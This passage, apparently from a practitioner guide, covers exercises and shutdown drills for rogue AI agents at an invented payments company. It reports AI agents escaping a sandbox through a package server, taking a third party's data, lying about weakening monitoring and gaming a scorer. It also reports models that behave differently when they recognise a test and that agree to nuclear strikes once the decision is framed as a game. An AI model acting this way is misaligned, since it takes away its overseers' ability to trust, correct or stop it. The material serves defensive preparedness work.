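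Joint Forces Command later acknowledged much of this in its 752-page final report. In a passage Zenko quotes, the report says that limits on the red team grew until "the end state was scripted", which ensured a blue victory. The command also conceded that early changes to the rules caused confusion and might have given the blue team an advantage.

In the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), Kernan defended the event as an experiment with other aims than a fair fight. It had to test how commanders planned and coordinated a landing, and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours, so the troops couldn't wait for chemical contamination to clear as they would have in a real war. Kernan also blamed the sinking partly on the simulation. The live ships had to keep to training lanes near the shore, and the software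 put the simulated fleet in the same place, whereas the real Navy would have stayed over the horizon. The organizers had also switched off some of the ships' defenses because those defenses were attacking simulated civilian traffic.

Van Riper's report partly answers the argument about defenses. It says that the simulated ships could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft, but that removing all hits by those missiles would have saved only one ship. The report doesn't establish how the fleet would have done farther out to sea, so the figure of 19 ships is weak evidence about a real war.

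Kernan was probably right to reset the fleet. The alternative was to send thousands of people home, and the blue team applied what it had learned and fought off later attacks. The mistake was treating the scripted part as evidence that the concepts worked. Zenko reports that senior officials declared all 11 major concepts validated. Kernan was more careful at the September briefing, saying that only two of the four main concepts were ready to go forward.

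A company may also need to reset an exercise. If Brackwater's red team corrupts the merchants' balances in the first 40 minutes, the control team will still have a restart decision and a journalist's call to test. It can rewind play as long as it tells participants, records the original outcome as a result of the exercise, and gives them no credit for a success the control team arranged. The red team should know its limits before play begins. Brackwater's list of accounts and machines is a fair limit because it reflects the agents' real access. It would be unfair for the control team to invent a ban because the agent is winning.

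Millennium Challenge limited Van Riper's information in a way worth copying. His workstations filtered out the blue force's true positions, so he had to work from what his side could have observed. He did know the exercise schedule, though, and Kernan complained that he used it to predict the blue team's moves. A rogue agent wouldn't know when the exercise has to end, so the people playing it should try to ignore the schedule.

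### A language model playing in text

A language model can play the agent without touching any systems. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which each prompt contains a description of the character, the history of the game as that character knows it, and a question such as what the character does next. For Brackwater, the prompt would include the owner's instruction, the agent's access, the state of the job and any error messages. The model answers in text and the control team decides the result. This is quick and cheap, and it may produce moves that nobody on the red team would have thought of.

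Most experiments with models in wargames have asked whether they can stand in for people. An early one, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), compared how 214 national security experts in 48 teams and simulated teams run by three OpenAI models handled the same US–China crisis. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the humans did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The simulated team members hardly ever argued, and describing them as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference. These models are now obsolete, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

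*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a more recent test that is closer to a company's exercise. In November 2025, ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 NATO defense attachés and senior officers in an Arctic crisis. A gamemaster checked its moves for obvious errors but didn't rewrite them. The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found the moves coherent over several turns, and the model's speed kept the human players under pressure. Some of its moves divided the players. For example, when they tried to inspect a Russian platform, the model responded with a protest to the United Nations and staged media footage, and the players disagreed about whether to press on.

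The reviewers also found the model too calm and efficient to be a realistic Russia. It never made a nuclear threat or took a disproportionate step, and its plans went ahead without the usual delays and confusion. It cited a maritime convention to justify a kind of safety zone that the convention doesn't provide for, and offered Poland better terms on gas exports that Russia doesn't make. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the prompt, which penalized escalation. No human team played Russia in the same crisis, so the test doesn't show whether people would have done better.

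Other work suggests that the wording of the task can matter as much as the choice of model. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play 21 simulated nuclear crises. Claude Sonnet 4 won every game without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75% with one. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, expected similar escalation in their own games, but the models found ways out of the crisis. When one side received an explicit objective to settle the dispute on its terms, the game went nuclear. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in other ways, so they don't claim to have found the cause.

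For a rogue-agent exercise, this is a reason to give the model the owner's exact instruction and nothing more dramatic. If the prompt tells the model to act like a rogue AI, it will, and nobody will learn how the owner's instruction could have led to that behavior. The red team should also try the prompt with and without Friday's payout deadline, because the deadline may greatly change what the model does.

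A single answer from a model is also unreliable. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models many versions of 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 responses. They asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed just 43% of the time. A red team can also ask for each important move five times to see whether the model has a usual response. But League and Dawson warn that repetition can't reveal a bias that appears in every answer, so it is worth asking another developer's model as well.

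A believable game may still be wrong in its details. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) reports that groups of model agents reproduced human cooperation overall, but the individual agents did not behave like individual people. An exercise depends heavily on individual moves, such as which alert the agent turns off next.

Some objections to using models as players are weaker for rogue-agent exercises than for military games. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that models playing wargames provide data about models, not people. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?* (2025), two RAND researchers warn that replacing human actors with AI may teach more about how people interact with machines than about the problem being studied. In a rogue-agent exercise, the adversary is supposed to be an AI, and the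 exercise is meant to test how people respond to it. The excessive calm that made ChatGPT a poor stand-in for Russia might not matter much either.

But unlike an agent at work, a model that describes an agent's actions never has to wait for a slow server or cope with a failed command unless somebody invents one. It may also repeat familiar stories. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever the situation. Models are trained on a lot of fiction about rogue AI, so one playing Brackwater's agent might well try to escape onto the internet when it only needs to finish a migration.

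A good compromise is for the model to propose several moves, each with a reason, and for the human red team to pick one and check it against the agent's real access. Panda and Reddie favor this supporting role for the model. The reasons help the team weed out silly moves, though a model's account of its reasoning can be false. Someone should also be ready to take over if the model refuses. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer direct questions about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game.

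### A real agent in an isolated copy

The most realistic option is to let a real agent do the job in a copy of the company's systems. For Brackwater, engineers would build a ledger with invented merchants, a job queue, the alert, and an imitation of the bank's website. They would leave the old script with its password on the maintenance machine, give the agent the owner's instruction, and watch what it does. This produces genuine logs that reflect the agent's real speed, and probably some actions that no writer would have invented. But the setup may take weeks of engineering.

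The agent may do its job properly during the exercise. If it turns off the alert in one run out of 20, a live session has a 95% chance of being uneventful. Engineers can instead run the agent many times before the exercise. At the same rate, 20 runs have a 64% chance of producing at least one useful incident, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. The control team can then use the logs of a bad run as injects. The logs are fixed, so a human red team has to take over when a participant intervenes.

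If the agent were ordered to misbehave, its actions would count as instructed under the agencies' definition, and the run would not show what the agent does by itself. Ordering it would save time, though, and the logs would still look authentic. Even an unprompted bad run can mislead, because participants may think it is typical when the engineers picked it from 60 runs.

Safety is the main reason not to start with this option. The guidance by NIST, NSA and CISA recommends testing control measures with both humans and AI systems before relying on them. But it says to use AI systems for such red-teaming only where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems", which excludes setups where harm is merely unlikely. The agencies list AI red-teaming of critical systems as an area for future work, so detailed instructions probably won't come soon.

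Before running a live agent, a company should be able to confirm all of the following conditions. The first five are adapted for exercises from the agencies' general advice on controlling agents.

- The copy runs on machines that the company will delete afterwards, and it shares no servers, accounts or storage with live systems.
- The agent has only the access that its task needs. All passwords and customer records in the copy are fake.
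- The agent has no internet access if it can do without. Otherwise it can reach only approved addresses, through a gateway that someone monitors.
- The instructions state the limits of the task, including that the agent must stay inside the copy.
- Staff can shut down the whole environment within seconds, and they have tried it.
- A safety officer who takes no part in the exercise watches the agent and can end the session without asking anyone.
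- Everyone knows a phrase that means "this is real", in case an actual incident begins during play.

The agencies also advise operators to expect that agents will often find misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Because OpenAI's agents got out through their package server, engineers should install all the software the agent needs beforehand and have someone who didn't build the copy look for remaining connections. If the company can't meet these conditions, recorded logs from an ordinary job and a human red team are a good substitute.

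### When the agent recognizes a test

An agent may behave differently if it can tell that nothing is at stake. A copy of a company's systems contains many clues, such as merchants with made-up names, an empty message history, or a bank website with only 140 files. An agent that would turn off an alert in the real system might leave it alone in the copy because it has worked out that somebody is watching.

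Recognizing a test can also make an agent behave worse. It may try to fool the scorer, as OpenAI's agents did in July, or ignore a rule because it assumes the systems are fake. When a model refuses a direct question but then agrees to order a nuclear strike in an academic game, it is similarly hard to know which response better predicts what it would do in a real situation.

Engineers can make the copy more convincing with realistic names, old messages and background activity, but they must not connect it to live systems or use real passwords. They can also run two versions, one labeled as a test, and compare how often the agent breaks a limit in each. A clear difference would suggest that recognizing a test changes the agent's behavior. Finding no difference wouldn't prove much, since the agent may have recognized both as tests. The agent's written reasoning can help if it mentions a test,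 but if it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the agent didn't recognize one.

If the agent recognizes that its environment is a copy, that is a serious problem for anyone trying to measure how often it misbehaves. It matters less in an exercise, where the agent's job is to give people something to respond to. An agent that misbehaves because it recognized the copy can still trigger an alert that an engineer has to interpret. But the company shouldn't tell its board that 60 runs of good behavior show the agent is safe.

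### How capable to make the agent

A scenario can go out of date within months. The model in Wolfe's game was already old in November 2025, and Payne was using GPT-5.2 by February. A red team that relies on memory will probably portray last year's agents, while one that relies on headlines may portray an agent with unlimited abilities.

A better approach is to set the level from current published evaluations and write it down before play. The red team looks up the exact model version that the company's agents use, in the developer's safety reports and in independent tests. It then translates the results into a few rules about what the agent can do. The record for Brackwater could look like this:

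| What to set | Where to look | Setting for the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The company's inventory | The version in use on the day the red team sets the level |
| Skill at finding weaknesses | Published security evaluations | Finds any password stored on a machine it can reach, but can't break into the bank's own servers |
| Length of unaided work | Published tests on long software tasks | Works through the night without help |
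| Speed | Logs of the company's own agents | 140 downloads in 35 minutes |
| Coordination | The company's system settings | Agents share a job queue but can't send each other messages |

The record should include the date, the names and scores of the evaluations, and the conditions of each test. Evaluators may switch off safeguards, allow many attempts or leave out human defenders, so a high score doesn't mean the agent would succeed at Brackwater on its first try. The control team can still use the score in adjudication. If a model completes a similar task in 30% of attempts, the team can start from 30% and adjust for the differences. Where no evaluation fits, assuming a capable agent is safer and follows the agencies' advice to expect agents to find weaknesses.

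The company should check the record again shortly before the exercise and whenever it repeats the scenario. Developers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a red team that uses a model for suggestions should also keep to one exact version. League and Dawson recommend this for experiments, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the players or the software caused a different result. For a second session, the red team can raise the agent's level to that of the strongest model the company expects to deploy within the next six months.

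The exercise also needs a dated record of the participants' tools. In Millennium Challenge, the blue team had weapons that the Pentagon didn't plan to field until well after 2007, while the red team was supposed to use only what its country could have had by 2007. A company makes the same mistake if it lets responders halt every agent with a tool that its engineers haven't finished building.

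## Drilling the alarm, the shutdown and the recovery

Even a finished tool may fail the first time someone needs it. In a tabletop exercise, discussion of the shutdown often ends when someone says "we would switch it off." The speaker is assuming, without proof, that the alert will wake somebody, that this person can find every copy of the agent and is allowed to stop them, that the command will work, and that nothing will restart the agent. A drill can test each of these assumptions.

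### Google's imaginary earthquake

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, have tested such assumptions since 2006 in a program called Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. They deliberately cause failures in live systems to see how the technology and the staff cope, a practice called fault injection or chaos engineering. *Weathering the Unexpected*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a drill based on an imaginary earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California.

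The testers took down a data center that housed internal systems. Some teams tried moving their services to their workstations, but this failed because the testers had also disconnected the headquarters. The outage also broke the login systems in unexpected ways and locked most teams out of their workstations. Offices elsewhere needed to take over the on-call work, but redirecting alerts to them depended on a system the outage had affected. The system for approving internal requests survived but was useless, because all the important approvers were in Mountain View and only they could change who approved what.

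In Google's first DiRT exercise, just one person found the emergency communications plan and joined the right conference call. More than 100 people found it in the next drill, and Google learned that the conference line could hold only 40.

A shutdown procedure for agents could fail in similar ways. The stop command may require a login that the incident has broken, or the one manager who can order a stop may be on a plane. Few companies could copy Google's whole DiRT program, which takes hundreds of people several days and has caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Most of Google's operations teams were running smaller tests before DiRT began, and those are a better model for a company's first drill.

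### Parts of the response to test for real

A company can test each part of the response separately, with a harmless program standing in for the agent.

| Part | Live test | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| Paging | Trigger a harmless alert at 2 a.m. on a Saturday | A person responds, or the page moves on to a deputy who does |
| Finding every copy | Start several copies on different machines | Responders find them all without knowing the number beforehand |
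| Revoking credentials | Disable the program's account while it is working | Existing sessions end, and new logins fail |
| Halting work | Stop one copy between batches and another halfway through a batch | No copy takes a new job |
| Preserving logs | Save the logs elsewhere, then wipe the machine | An analyst can reconstruct the last hour from the saved logs |
| Checking that the agent is gone | Have a colleague look for new activity | Nothing appears, even after the next scheduled restart |
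| Restarting safely | Resume the interrupted job with tighter access | The right person approves it, and no work is missing or duplicated |

The time in the first row comes from SANS, which asks whether a slow attack starting then would get anyone paged within the hour. Testing the logs has to include reading them. *Failure Is Not an Option* (Haney, 2015), a Google engineer's workshop notes, retells a story about a company whose backup system regularly reported which files it had saved. After a fire, the staff found that the tapes contained only those reports. The story is hearsay, but the same mistake is easy to make with an agent's logs. Saul recommends that analysts practice retrieving the evidence, including the agent's prompts, outputs and decisions, because nobody can collect it afterwards if the system never recorded it.

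### What to catalogue first

Before the drill, the company needs a list of what it might have to stop. *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a complete inventory of the models in use, with their owners, data, risks and importance. In its sample division of duties, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, lawyers advise, and communications staff are kept informed. CoSAI wrote the framework mainly for attacks on AI systems.

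An inventory of models isn't detailed enough for a shutdown, though, because dozens of agents may use the same model. Saul recommends listing every account, key and token that an AI system creates, including the links through which agents trust each other. Each needs a human owner, a record of the business function it supports, and a tested way to revoke it. He suggests starting with one system. For that system, responders also need to know where copies run, what restarts them, which services depend on them, and how the business could manage without them temporarily.

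The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sorts AI systems by whether staff can observe what they are doing and whether staff can control them. Staff who can control an agent but can't see what it is doing are likely to make the excessive shutdowns that the institute warns about. If they can see it but can't stop it, they can only watch. The institute presents this as a conceptual framework, not a test. Managers may well be too optimistic about where their own agents fall in it, and a drill can correct that.

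### Two tests without warning

In August 2026, CISA published an account of two red-team tests in which its specialists broke into the real networks of organizations that had volunteered. The tests ran at the same time and used similar methods. At a government organization, the security staff received alerts about the intrusion but did not respond, as Starks reported in *Water sector passes, government sector fails attempts to spot and halt* (2026). Thousands of false alarms, some rated more severe, had obscured the real ones.

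The staff did review some of the real alerts, but they marked the activity as a false alarm because they couldn't work out who owned the system or what it did, according to *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026). They also had no written procedure for escalating a problem and tended to wait when they were unsure. Staff could easily dismiss alerts about an agent in the same way if its account isn't in any inventory.

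At a water utility, the defenders isolated three compromised computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes. To continue the test, insiders who knew about it had to give the red team access to another machine. The red team then took full control of the network and reached every employee's email, though the defenders caught it again near the systems that control the plant. The utility responded much faster, but the word "passes" in the headline overstates the result.

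WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026), a summary for the water industry, attributes the utility's speed to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act. At the government organization, staff were unsure who had that authority. This explanation is plausible, but two organizations are too few to rule out others. Isolating an office computer is also an easy decision, and the same defenders might have hesitated much longer before stopping an agent that was moving the company's money.

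### Announced and unannounced drills

The tests revealed so much partly because the defenders weren't expecting them. An analyst who knows that a test is due this afternoon will look harder at a low-severity alert. An unannounced drill therefore shows whether people notice a problem, answer the page and act while they are busy with other things, while an announced drill shows whether the procedure and tools work when everybody is ready. Haney describes how five people, after weeks of preparation, took nine hours to move Google's headquarters file servers to a backup site in another state, and asks what the move would have looked like with less than an hour's notice.

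It makes sense to announce the first drills of a stop or a restart. If the command fails even when everyone is ready, a surprise drill would add risk and teach the company little more. A company can test paging without warning almost from the start, because an unexpected page does little harm beyond interrupting someone's sleep. CISA has used the opposite order in an assessment, first imitating attackers to see how long they could stay in a network and then working directly with the defenders. That order suits a test of detection, but a company drilling a shutdown should first know that it can reverse the shutdown.

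Surprise drills are stressful for staff. Business Insider reports that the ten engineers behind DiRT strike their targets without warning, and one heading in its article is "Angry, tense and caffeinated". An engineer who spends an hour believing that she has stopped the company's payments may reasonably resent it. After several false emergencies, staff may also assume that a real one is another drill. One compromise is to announce the month but not the day, and to reveal the drill once someone has answered the page. Managers should also promise not to punish anyone for a poor result.

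Some people have to know about an unannounced drill in advance: the executive who approved it, the safety officer, and a manager who can protect the live service. The company should also warn any outsiders the responders might call, such as the cloud provider, a bank or the police. If the drill tests how the agent's owner reacts, the company can tell a colleague from the owner's team instead of the owner.

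### What is different about stopping an agent

Responders need a way to communicate that the agent can't read, known as an out-of-band channel. An agent that handles support tickets or schedules meetings may have legitimate access to the company's email and chat. CISA's red team read the government organization's security emails to find out whether anyone had noticed it. It also recorded keystrokes and screens on the security staff's computers, so opening a new chat group on those computers would not have helped. A phone call on separate devices is safer, with the numbers kept on paper. The drill should check that everyone can join the call, and the plan for the drill should be stored where the agents can't read it.

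Stopping an agent can also leave work half finished. As Saul warned, this may corrupt data that other systems rely on. One solution is to tell the agent to finish its current batch and exit, but this works only if the agent obeys. The company also needs a hard stop that doesn't require the agent's cooperation, and should practice repairing any damage it causes.

Other services may fail too, including those needed for the recovery. @Scale (2026), an engineering conference, published an account of a faulty scheduler, the software that starts and stops jobs in a data center. The scheduler wrongly stopped a service it depended on, so it broke down and engineers couldn't undo the change in the normal way. Only one data center failed, because the company introduced changes in stages. Responders should check that the shutdown won't disable the tools they need to restart.

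Finally, someone has to decide what happens if nobody answers the page. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that an operator's control policy include automated enforcement, and OpenAI plans to end its evaluations automatically if nobody responds. In December 2026, CISA called for faster containment and advance authorization (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, 2026). CISA was concerned with attackers' agents, but advance authorization would also save time in containing a company's own.

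An automatic stop could interrupt important work because of a false alarm, with nobody there to restart it. Whether this matters depends on how much delay the work can tolerate. Brackwater's ledger job has eight spare hours, so software could pause it after a page goes unanswered for 30 minutes, and staff would still have most of the night to review the decision. A job with no spare time would need a second person on call. The agent's accounts must not be able to change the automatic stop. The company can test the stop by asking the on-call engineer to ignore a page.

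### How to run a drill

The same preparation works for most stop drills, whether or not the company announces them:

1. Get written permission from the executive who would answer for an outage. It should state the date, the systems, the longest acceptable interruption and who can end the drill.
2. Build a harmless stand-in for the agent. A short program without an AI model is enough for testing a stop. It should do simple work with invented data, under an account created for the drill.
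3. Limit the scope to named machines and accounts, and start in an isolated copy if nobody has tried the procedure before. Google exempts services that it knows would fail, but counts them as having failed already. A company can do the same, as long as it fixes them later.
4. Appoint observers. One records what the responders do and when, another watches the live services, and a third checks independently whether the stand-in has stopped.
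5. Choose a word that ends the drill at once. Anyone may use it without giving a reason. Every drill message should also begin with "DRILL", so that nobody mistakes it for a real warning.
6. Write a rollback plan for undoing each change, and try it before the drill. It should include a way to restore the service without the tools that the drill might disable.
7. Agree that a real incident takes priority. If one begins, the drill leader ends the drill, removes the stand-in and gives the responders a list of everything the drill changed. Otherwise they may waste time investigating its traces. Staff should treat any alert without the "DRILL" label as real.

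Google tries to keep its tests from affecting outside users, but the accidental outages show that rules can't guarantee this. Google also keeps technical experts in a command center to reverse a test that goes wrong. For a small drill, one safety officer who can restore the service is probably enough.

### A stop drill at the payments company

Brackwater Payments wants to know whether its on-call engineer can stop every maintenance agent within 20 minutes of an alert. She knows the drill will happen one afternoon this week. Three copies of a simple program stand in for the agents on two spare machines. They take jobs from a separate queue, and each writes 200 invented records a minute to a test database. They share an account in the login system that the real agents use, because the drill has to test that system.

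The procedure has four steps: pause the queue, tell the agents to finish their current batch and exit, disable their account in case any remain, and check that nothing is running. The drill team has secretly set one agent to ignore the exit command and has planted a decoy password to trigger the alert. SANS recommends decoys for real monitoring, since an agent that issues thousands of commands is likely to try a decoy.

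| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A copy tries the decoy password, and an alert marked "DRILL" pages the on-call engineer |
| 2 | She answers and joins the emergency call on a separate phone |
| 5 | She finds all three copies in the job records |
| 7 | The deputy head of operations orders the stop |
| 8 | The engineer pauses the queue |
| 9 | She sends the exit command, and two copies finish their batches and exit by minute 11 |
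| 12 | She disables the account to cut off the third copy |
| 13 | She reports that everything has stopped |
| 15 | A colleague checks the database and sees that the number of records is still rising |
| 18 | They find that the third copy is using a session it opened 20 minutes before the alert. Disabling the account blocks new logins, but open sessions last for an hour |
| 20 | The time limit passes. The procedure has no step for ending a session |
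| 25 | The drill leader says the word that ends the drill, and the safety officer switches off both machines |
| 32 | An analyst has saved the logs, and an observer confirms that the real agents were unaffected |
| 45 | With the deputy's approval, the safety officer restarts the job from the last complete batch. No records are missing or duplicated |

The third copy wrote 2,600 records after the engineer disabled its account, and it could have kept writing until minute 40 if the drill had continued. The fault is realistic, because access tokens can keep a session open after an account is disabled, and CISA found that neither of the organizations it tested had a process for revoking compromised tokens.

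Brackwater's engineers add a command that ends all of an agent's sessions and instructions for switching off its machines if that fails. They should then repeat the drill with a copy that ignores the exit command, since the original procedure worked on the two copies that obeyed it. They should also keep the independent check, because without it Brackwater would have recorded a successful stop in 13 minutes.

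## Scoring the response

Brackwater's stop drill counts as either a 13-minute success or a failure, depending on what stops the clock. Planners therefore need to write down, before the exercise begins, what starts the clock for each time measure and what evidence stops it.

### Five intervals to time

| Interval | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Signal to notice | The agent's first unauthorized action leaves a trace | A person decides that the trace needs following up |
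| Notice to correct diagnosis | That person makes the decision | Someone names the company's own agent as the cause and has evidence for it |
| Alert to stop | The first alert goes out | Someone gives the first order that actually halts the agent's work |
| Stop to verified containment | That order takes effect | A second person confirms from independent records that no copy is working |
| Diagnosis to notification | Someone makes the correct diagnosis | The affected party receives a warning it can act on |

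The intervals overlap, so their sum would be meaningless. A team can, and often should, stop an agent hours before it understands what the agent was doing. The time until an alert and the time until someone notices need to be measured separately because software can raise an alert that nobody reads.

The July 2026 incident shows how much scores depend on these rules. According to OpenAI, the first note on the agents' message board dates from 12 May, about two weeks before an internal team noticed the board. Agents gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, and responders found signs of it just under nine days later. The time from alert to stop was 5 hours and 34 minutes if measured from the 19 July alert, but about eight days if measured from the 27 June alert until responders took the server offline. The time from stop to verified containment was ten days, but a scorer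 who accepted the mistaken report of 23 July would have recorded four days.

The time from diagnosis to notification looks excellent by comparison. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and told the public a day later. But by then nine days had passed since agents first took data from Hugging Face's internal systems. A team can do well on this interval by being slow to diagnose, so the time from the first harm to the first warning is also worth recording.

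In CISA's two red-team tests, the water utility isolated computers in 2, 10 and 20 minutes, while the government organization did not respond at all. The headline of IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) uses the utility's fastest time, but its median was 10 minutes (a SOC is a security operations center). An average over only those who responded would leave out the government organization, which had the worst result. If a team hasn't stopped the agent by the end of a four-hour exercise, the scorer should write "not within four hours" and count it as a failure.

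In a tabletop exercise, the control team partly determines the recorded times, because the on-call engineer can't notice anything before she receives the first inject. Scorers should label these times as story time and use drills to measure real response speeds.

### Legal deadlines for notification

The law sets its own deadlines for reporting incidents to governments, at least for companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, which is already in force, requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

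New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, with the same 24-hour rule for imminent danger, but it doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its code of practice, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines in days for developers that sign it.

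| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Discovery of the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life or of serious injury |
| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from 1 January 2027 | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same emergencies |
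| Code of practice (EU) | Voluntary way to meet a legal duty | The developer learns of its model's involvement | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |

The starting points matter as much as the deadlines. In New York, a developer won't be able to delay the deadline by putting off a decision about what happened, because knowing enough facts also starts the clock. During an exercise, the lawyer can record when each clock started, and the evaluator can check that against what the team had learned by then.

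Both state laws are narrow. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), loss of control of a model counts in California only if it causes death or bodily injury, and New York's law has the same condition (New York State Legislature). Both laws also cover a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer could build an inject around that clause, since the agent that falsely denied weakening OpenAI's monitoring raises the question of whether a model deceived its developer in this way. Brackwater falls outside both laws because it doesn't train frontier models, so its deadlines would come from its contract with the bank and from data-protection law, which in the EU often means 72 hours for a breach of personal data.

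A legal reporting deadline is a poor target for how quickly to warn a victim. Fifteen days from 20 July would have run until 4 August, but Hugging Face needed to replace its stolen credentials sooner. The reports also go to a government office, which may not tell the affected company anything.

At NIST's May workshop, the Frontier Model Forum warned against reporting deadlines that are too short for thorough analysis. As an industry body, it has an interest in longer deadlines, and both state laws let a developer amend its first report. Its other warning, that a duty to report is no substitute for the ability to respond, is easier to accept. A team that files a perfect report while the agent is still running should get full marks for reporting but none for stopping the agent.

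### When stopping is worth the cost

Speed alone is a bad measure of a response, because the team with the shortest time from alert to stop may simply be the one that stops everything whenever an alert arrives.

A better test is whether stopping made sense on the evidence available. Let *p* be the probability that the incident is real, *L* the loss that a stop would prevent, and *S* the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

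*p* × *L* > *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* / *L*.

Suppose that pausing Brackwater's migration for a few hours costs $40,000 in overtime and repairs, and that a rogue agent left running would cost $2 million. Pausing is worthwhile if the chance that the agent is rogue is above 40,000 / 2,000,000, or 2%. An engineer who is 95% sure that the alert is harmless should still pause the migration, because the remaining 5% is above that threshold.

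The threshold moves when the options change:

- If half the damage is already done, a stop prevents only $1 million and the threshold doubles to 4%.
- If an engineer watches every step and could limit the loss to $200,000, the threshold for stopping rises to 20%. This is why letting the job run under supervision until 06:00 can be defensible.
- If the stop would last more than eight hours and cost $600,000 in compensation to merchants, the threshold for that longer stop is 30%.

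The loss has to include losses to other parties. An operator that counts only its own will set the threshold for stopping too high, because it bears the losses from stopping, while much of the damage from continuing may fall on a company like Hugging Face.

Responders can apply the rule in many cases without a precise estimate. For example, they don't need one if they themselves think there is a one-in-five chance that the agent is out of control and a pause costs $40,000. The rule can't settle close cases, because nobody can tell a 1% chance from a 3% chance in the middle of an incident.

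The evaluator has to judge the decision by what people knew when they made it. The simplest method is to have the decision-makers privately write down their estimate of *p* at two or three fixed points, before they learn the answer. If an engineer puts *p* at 10%, stopping the job is a good decision and letting it run is a bad one, even if the cause turns out to be a harmless software fault. By the same standard, the decision of 27 June would have been questionable even if the agents had never left OpenAI's network.

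The costs belong in a written policy. According to Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, the agencies' October guidance recommends that companies have "shut down policies" that govern when to take a model or test offline. It also recommends that executives be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, after being briefed on the risks. These recommendations could conflict during a night shift. If an executive has to approve every pause, the wait adds to the alert-to-stop time, and evaluators should record it separately. Executives can instead approve the cost figures beforehand and let the on-call engineer apply them. The executives would still decide on the restart, when there is usually more time.

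#### Counting needless shutdowns

Needless shutdowns should be on the scorecard too, but a low threshold will produce many of them. If 50 alerts each have a 2% chance of being real, stopping the agent every time costs 50 × $40,000, or $2 million, and prevents an average of one $2 million incident. The company breaks even on average, although about 49 of the stops are unnecessary, and punishing the engineer for those would teach her to wait.

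A stop deserves criticism when the evidence available at the time was too weak to justify it. If only one alert in 500 were real, stopping for all of them would cost $20 million to prevent a single $2 million incident. The control team has to include some harmless alerts to test whether participants can tell them from real ones. Otherwise the best strategy in the exercise is to stop everything, and participants will quickly learn to do that.

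### Evaluator guides and ratings

An evaluator who arrives with a blank notebook will mostly record what was interesting. HSEEP, the US manual for emergency exercises, uses exercise evaluation guides to prevent this. Each guide lists an objective, the target for it, and the critical tasks that the participants should perform, with space for notes. For Brackwater's stop, the guide could ask for these facts:

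- the time of the first alert
- who first proposed a stop, and what evidence that person had seen
- who gave the order, and its exact wording
- which agents and queues actually stopped
- who checked, and in which records.

The evaluator fills in these facts during play and rates the performance afterwards. HSEEP has four ratings:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P: performed without challenges | The team achieved the objective, followed its plans, and caused no trouble for other work |
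| S: performed with some challenges | As above, but there was room to be more effective or efficient |
| M: performed with major challenges | The team achieved the objective but harmed other work, created extra risks or departed from its plans |
| U: unable to be performed | The team did not achieve the objective |

These ratings are quick to read but don't show how much judgment went into them. Suppose Brackwater's objective is to halt every maintenance agent by 06:00. At 05:20 the team halts the agent moving the ledger but forgets the queue, and another agent picks up the job. At 06:40 the team stops all the agents and the queue. One evaluator, an engineer, gives an M because the team found and fixed its own mistake. The other, a compliance manager, gives a U because the deadline had passed.

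The compliance manager is right under HSEEP's definitions, since the time limit was part of the objective. But the notes should include the engineer's observation, which is useful and isn't captured by the letter rating. For the next exercise, the guide should state that missing a time limit results in a U.

#### Measuring agreement

With enough items, planners can measure whether two evaluators are applying the same standard. In this invented result, both evaluators judged whether the team carried out 20 expected actions:

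| | Manager: done | Manager: not done |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineer: done** | 14 | 3 |
| **Engineer: not done** | 1 | 2 |

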